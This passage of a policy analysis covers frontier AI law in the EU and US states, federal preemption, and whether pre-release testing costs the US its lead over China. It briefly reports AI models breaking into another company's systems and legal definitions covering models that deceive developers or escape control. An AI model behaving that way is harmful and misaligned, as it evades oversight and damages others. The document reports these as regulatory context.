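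These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). This is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to block a release. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale for some time before officials act.

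The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about a third the size of the technical staff at Britain's institute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

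In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It is too early to know whether the Commission would ever restrict a leading American model.

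The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). When the Commission proposed the delay, it linked the new dates to the readiness of technical standards that companies would need in order to comply. Legislators who set a date for compulsory AI testing could face the same problem if the tests weren't ready.

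### Has the EU's law spread?

Some laws outside the EU resemble the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has stricter rules for "high-impact" uses of AI, much like the EU's high-risk category. But its threshold for the largest models is 10^26 operations, the American figure. In Illinois, a state senator introduced a bill in February 2026 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026)). Developers could have qualified for this protection by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules, but the state passed a different bill.

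The American state laws and the EU's code both require a published safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports. CSIS doubts that Bradford's Brussels effect explains this similarity. It points out that Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold, and that EU negotiators used it as a reference point. Many of the same people worked on the rules in both places, and the same few companies lobbied in both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill and then led a working group on the EU's code.

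This explanation seems right, although the think tank had a reason to favour it. In its report, the think tank urges Washington to build on the state laws, which is easier to argue for if they didn't come from Europe. But one of the report's two authors works for a political group in the European Parliament and has little reason to play down Europe's influence. Three states' laws still use the threshold from Biden's order, which Trump revoked, so a national rule can influence other governments even after the country that made it has abandoned it.

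It is also hard to tell whether the EU has changed what companies do. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found in 2025 that companies' published safety frameworks already matched much of the code. But many developers had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the code was finished, so the companies probably influenced the code more than it influenced them. The AI Office has since held technical talks with developers to improve how they assess risks. If a developer fixes a flaw because of those talks, people outside Europe will probably benefit too.

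Companies can instead keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could handle images, and Apple delayed its AI features in the EU until the following spring. These cases show that a company can treat Europe differently, which weakens the EU's influence over what it does elsewhere. They don't show that the AI Act drives products away, because Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, in which the main dispute was over privacy law, and Apple blamed competition law.

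American pressure could further weaken the EU's influence. Soares notes that Donald Trump has threatened the EU over fines under its other digital laws. Any serious penalty under the AI Act is likely to fall on an American company. The EU backed down over its charge on foreign airlines when powerful governments objected, and it might do so again.

### How three states came to have similar laws

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, went much further than the EU's law. It would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.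 A year later he signed SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis called "very light-touch".

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but lawmakers then dropped the ban and replaced the Act's text with one closely based on California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

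| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
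| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger.

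New York gave up a stricter rule to match California's milder SB 53, the reverse of the usual California effect. But it kept its shorter deadline, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets up an office that can write further rules. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. This is formally a market-access rule, but a company can satisfy it without passing any test. According to The Paypers, New York is also backing a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the office review companies' frameworks.

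Illinois adopted New York's deadline and penalties and California's whistleblower protections, which New York had dropped, and added a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed with votes from both parties (Daily Herald).

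### What the state laws have changed

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made those promises legally binding, and a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. About every three months, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from these models. Hassabis's tests would miss any such model that was never released.

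But the duties are easy to meet. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

California's SB 53 also defines a serious incident narrowly. An incident counts only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or the model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. So OpenAI may not have had to report to the state that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

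*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review published about a year after SB 53 passed, says governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid both by making companies supply evidence that governments can use to write better rules later. The review calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

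This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, though several of the review's writers have ties to the subject. One co-led the expert report that shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Nobody can yet say whether the law has made models safer, because the evidence is only starting to arrive. The office is required to publish yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027.

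### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. SB 813 lets the state give some auditors a higher credential as "independent verification organisations". Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the same idea, according to CSIS.

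Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 instead gives developers an incentive to hire one, because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. California therefore has rules for auditors but doesn't make audits compulsory. Illinois does, though it has no register of auditors.

Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. He also asked for expert advice on placing auditors inside frontier labs, reporting more loss-of-control incidents, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown capability. The advice may not lead to any new rules, but his request suggests that politicians can return to an idea they rejected once the risk seems more real.

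### The federal attempts to override state laws

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. Since then, according to CSIS, the Trump administration has tried several other ways to restrain the states:

- In July 2025 it recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules.
- In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court.
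- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state ones.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York has since opened the portal where developers must register. Congress could override the states, and under SB 53's own terms federal law would take precedence. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but adopt much the same frontier rules nationally.

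State laws may help to bring about a national one, because a company with three regulators has reason to prefer one. DuPont reasoned similarly when it chose a treaty over American rules alone. But a national law could also prevent states from setting stricter rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, argues that SB 53 falls far short of what the public needs. If Congress copied SB 53 and banned anything stricter, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. To guard against a weak federal standard, Illinois will treat one as equivalent to its own law only if it requires independent audits, but a federal law that overrode the whole Act would override that provision too.

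### Is there really a patchwork?

Lawyers describe the three state laws in nearly opposite terms. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. Both are partly right. One safety framework should satisfy most of the three states' requirements, but a developer must still deal with three agencies, pay fees in two states and track different deadlines. The easiest solution is probably to follow the strictest rule everywhere and report every incident within 72 hours. The fees and extra work are a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

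In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer make the more serious complaint that a few Democratic states are imposing their will on the rest of the country. The Civitas Institute adds that when a state regulates how companies train models, its mistakes also harm people elsewhere. These complaints are weaker against disclosure rules than against bans, because a Texan loses nothing when a company publishes a safety report for Californians. If New York had kept its original bill, state officials might have delayed a model for everyone.

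Supporters of state laws say that states can try different approaches and learn from them. CSIS calls the states laboratories, and Illinois will find out whether yearly audits are practical. But the same few companies operate in Illinois, California and New York, and an Illinois audit will examine a developer whose models people in the other two states also use, so nobody will be able to compare audited companies with similar unaudited ones. The states can learn what audits cost and what they uncover, but they will find it much harder to measure how much the audits improve safety.

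### Why disclosure spread and release bans did not

New York and Illinois adopted the main provisions of California's SB 53 within nine months, but no state has enacted a power to block the release of a model. CSIS attributes the loss of the stronger provisions largely to industry opposition. Developers had little reason to fight a duty to publish documents that most of them already published. If a release were blocked, however, they could lose months of sales, and a rival might release a similar model first.

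Disclosure rules are also easier for a government to administer. An emergency office with a small staff can receive incident reports, but an agency that blocks a model needs people who can test it and defend the decision in court. It also needs a standard for how much risk is too much, and nobody has agreed on one. SB 53 avoids the need for a common standard by letting each company set its own limits and then holding the company to them.

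Disclosure laws are also easier to combine than laws that let a state block a model. A company can write one safety report that satisfies three states, but if each state can veto a model, they may reach different decisions, and the company must either obey the strictest or keep the model out of some states. A national power to block releases would remove that problem within the United States, but the problem would remain between countries, as it does for medicines and aircraft.

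Hassabis's voluntary stage resembles the rules that spread, because it would place little burden on developers and build on what they already do. The mandatory stage would need tests and thresholds that other governments trust, and it would face the same opposition that got the release ban removed from New York's bill.

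## Whether testing at home gives ground to China

American developers opposed a power to block releases partly because a delay would cost them sales. In Washington the worry is that if the United States holds its models back and China doesn't, Americans will bear the burden of safety while China takes the lead. In September Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

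### Rules that bind only those who obey them

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives the most developed version of the argument. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that secret training runs are hard to detect, so under an international agreement an open society would visibly comply while an authoritarian one could do as it pleased. The rules would therefore restrain the competitors of the states that worry him most. He calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He adds that a developer that found American supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights.

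Foreign open-weight models make the problem worse, because no American test can stop people from downloading them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Its successor, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

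Koonin is right that secret training runs are hard to detect, but he goes too far when he writes that a credit card and a cloud account will suffice. Those are enough to train a small model, but a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The detection problem also applies only to limits on what countries build. A market-access rule still binds a developer that moves abroad if it wants to sell in that market.

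He would accept considerable oversight at home. Labs would have to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which could demand fixes before a problem became a crisis. But he opposes requiring approval before release, because it implies that a government can stop something. Whether it can depends largely on how soon a rival releases a model with the same abilities.

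### The size of the American lead

On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public American models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured the gap by finding when a proprietary model first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the figure for any date depends partly on who released a model last.

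The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

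These comparisons probably understate the lead, because they use public releases. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, the writer's personal estimate, to Epoch's long-run average of about seven months.

A 30-day review is shorter than any of these gaps. It would be about a third of Raschka's 93 days and about 15% of a six-and-a-half-month lead. The hacking figure is more useful for safety testing because hacking is among the abilities that testers look for.

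### What thirty days would cost

Between the end of training and the launch, a developer runs its own safety tests and prepares its product. A government review that runs alongside this work delays the release only if it takes longer than the work does, and then only by the difference. A 30-day review would delay the release by ten days if the other work took 20 days, and not at all if it took 40.

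Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the company had deployed some of the world's most capable models while having government experts test them before release. That is decent evidence that a company can do both, although Anthropic had full control over when to release and did not have to wait for the test results.

Suppose instead that the review delayed every release by the full 30 days. Each model would reach the public a month late, but models would keep coming out at the same rate, so the lead would shrink by 30 days but no further. If development itself slowed, the lead would keep shrinking every month. The table shows the American lead, in days of progress at today's pace, if China keeps its current pace. A negative number means China is ahead.

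| American policy | 93-day lead, after one year | 93-day lead, after two years | 198-day lead, after one year | 198-day lead, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review alongside other release work | 93 | 93 | 198 | 198 |
| Every release 30 days later | 63 | 63 | 168 | 168 |
| Development 10% slower | 57 | 20 | 162 | 125 |
| Development at half speed | −90 | −272 | 16 | −167 |

A lead of *G* days lasts *G*/(1 − *s*) days if American developers work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed. At half speed, a 93-day lead would last six months and a 198-day lead would last 13 months.

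In the second row, only the public lead shrinks. The developer can use the new model throughout the review to write code or design the next one, and the government could use it too. This is why a release test sets the country back so little in the race with China.

A late release costs a developer money that it could have spent on chips. But a customer who had to wait a month for a new American model could keep using the previous one, which would usually still be better than anything from China. The rival most likely to gain is another American lab whose model has already passed testing. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they are not yet in a strong position to win those customers.

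### How much China learns from American models

The table assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress, which is probably wrong. In distillation, a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

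The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese labs. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk, which describes this work, warns that there is little evidence to calibrate the estimate against. It also lists other advantages of being second, such as buying training data after its price has fallen, or using methods that American labs have already shown to work.

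If Chinese labs learn from American releases, delaying a release also delays what they can learn from it. *America First*, an August newsletter post from MTS Live, goes further and raises the possibility that American action alone might slow AI progress nearly as well as a global agreement would, and much sooner. Its writer calls the idea speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model comes from American ones.

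The measurement matters because an American delay narrows the public lead less if it also delays Chinese models. Suppose American releases come 30 days later and Chinese models arrive 15 days later as a result. The gap between public models then shrinks by 15 days, instead of the 30 it would shrink if none of the delay passed through to China, and the lead of the Americans' unreleased models grows by 15 days. If the Americans slowed development instead, and half of the slowdown passed through, their lead would last twice as long as with no pass-through. With American development at half speed, a 198-day lead would last about 26 months instead of 13.

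There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use, and they would keep inventing more. During an American pause, they could also keep learning from models already on the market, so they would presumably slow down only as they ran out of things to copy.

American labs are also trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for accounts that harvest answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around it. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning is also less effective when a model writes software, because the customer can see the code and most of the steps the model took.

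Better defences would widen the American lead, but they would weaken the case in *America First*, because an American slowdown would slow China less if China learned less from American models. A government therefore can't count both the wider lead and the slowdown in China as full benefits.

### Chip controls

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. The gap in what the labs can use is much smaller because Chinese companies get American chips in three ways. They buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. They get others from smugglers. They get the most by renting, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

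China can't easily replace these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

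Enforcement seems to have some effect. Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips after the United States threatened to restrict its supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Since the November rules on rented chips, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its planned releases. Tom's Hardware estimates that these rules and the defences against distillation could together widen the gap to nine months. That would add two or three months to the lead in hacking ability, more than a 30-day review could take away.

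The controls carry risks that testing doesn't. China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components (NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). The controls also need cooperation from the Netherlands and from the places where Chinese companies rent computing power, so they aren't purely a one-country measure.

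Some of the people who warn most about the race have been among the least supportive of these controls. Sacks said that every month counts, but he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and those sales also benefit his company. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because controls on chips and distillation hold back its competitors. But if a month is too much to lose to a 30-day review, selling chips that might save China several months is at least as hard to justify.

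### What China tests

Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, without refusing too many harmless ones.

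China already has something like the pre-launch test that Hassabis wants for America, and its developers have not been free to release whatever they like at home. But these tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells Chinese users, not whether it can break into a network or help make a pathogen. The rules also don't cover models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, which suggests that the rules do little to protect foreigners who download Chinese models.

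The Chinese government may soon have its own reasons to test for more. In June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model that matched Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A model that can be used to attack American networks could also be used against Chinese ones, and the government has been quick to regulate technology that threatens its control. Even so, it might not test for the same dangers as the United States or publish what it found.

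### Whether weaker rules bring security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts that AI is a matter of national security and asks whether dropping safety rules makes a country more secure. In his account, the case for dropping them assumes that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

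He counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is a good reason not to expect any one capability to stay exclusively American. But leading may still be valuable, because a country that is always six months ahead gets the newest capabilities first. Later estimates, which measure the gap in months, also suggest that the lead has lasted, even though China soon matches each model.

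Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. Testing rules can be worth having even if they don't increase innovation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the simpler argument that duties such as evaluating a model for dangerous abilities and reporting the results cost little.

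His third point is the best. If a dangerous capability will reach everyone within months, racing to it without safeguards also gives it to criminals and hostile states sooner. If a test finds a new hacking ability in an American model, banks and hospitals can use the warning to prepare for open-weight models that may have the same ability three to seven months later. Koonin wants governments to put defence ahead of restraint, and such warnings would help defenders. But testers would have to tell defenders what they found, which the secret American framework makes harder.

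Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, a larger lead always seemed better. Unless officials name a figure in advance, they can use "get ahead first" to reject regulation however large the lead is.

### What needs China's agreement

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Amodei, proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others to do so, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other labs.

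He acknowledges that the second step has a limit, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake democracies if they slow down by more than their lead. He therefore paired slower progress with tighter chip controls, and in November he backed three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

He described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express objects that there is no workable way to verify one of the higher levels, a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI is improving itself, whereas satellites could count missiles for the arms treaties of the 1970s.

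In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) discusses what Congress could do without China. He wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. Anthropic already keeps a newly trained frontier model out of most research on future models for 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Because the wait limits development, the lost progress accumulates. If each new model made researchers 20% faster than the last, a 90-day wait would lose 18 days of progress per model, or 72 days a year with four models a year. At that rate, China could erase a 93-day lead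 in about 16 months and a 198-day lead in less than three years. The wait would lose more progress as AI did more of the research, which is also when it would do the most good.

Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone therefore loses ground first to its American rivals. A national law would remove most of that problem without a treaty by making all American labs wait.

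The United States can adopt testing, audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports on its own without losing its lead over China, because they need not delay development by more than days. It can also delay every release by a fixed 30 days, provided the testers meet their deadline. A 90-day wait before a new model is used in AI research is sustainable for about a year, and Congress should require a review of the wait whenever the measured lead falls below a preset figure. Halving the speed of development could erase the lead in six to 13 months if China kept going, and a full pause would erase it in half that time. Measures this severe would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides were keeping it, unless Americans decided that losing control of their own systems was a greater danger than falling behind China.
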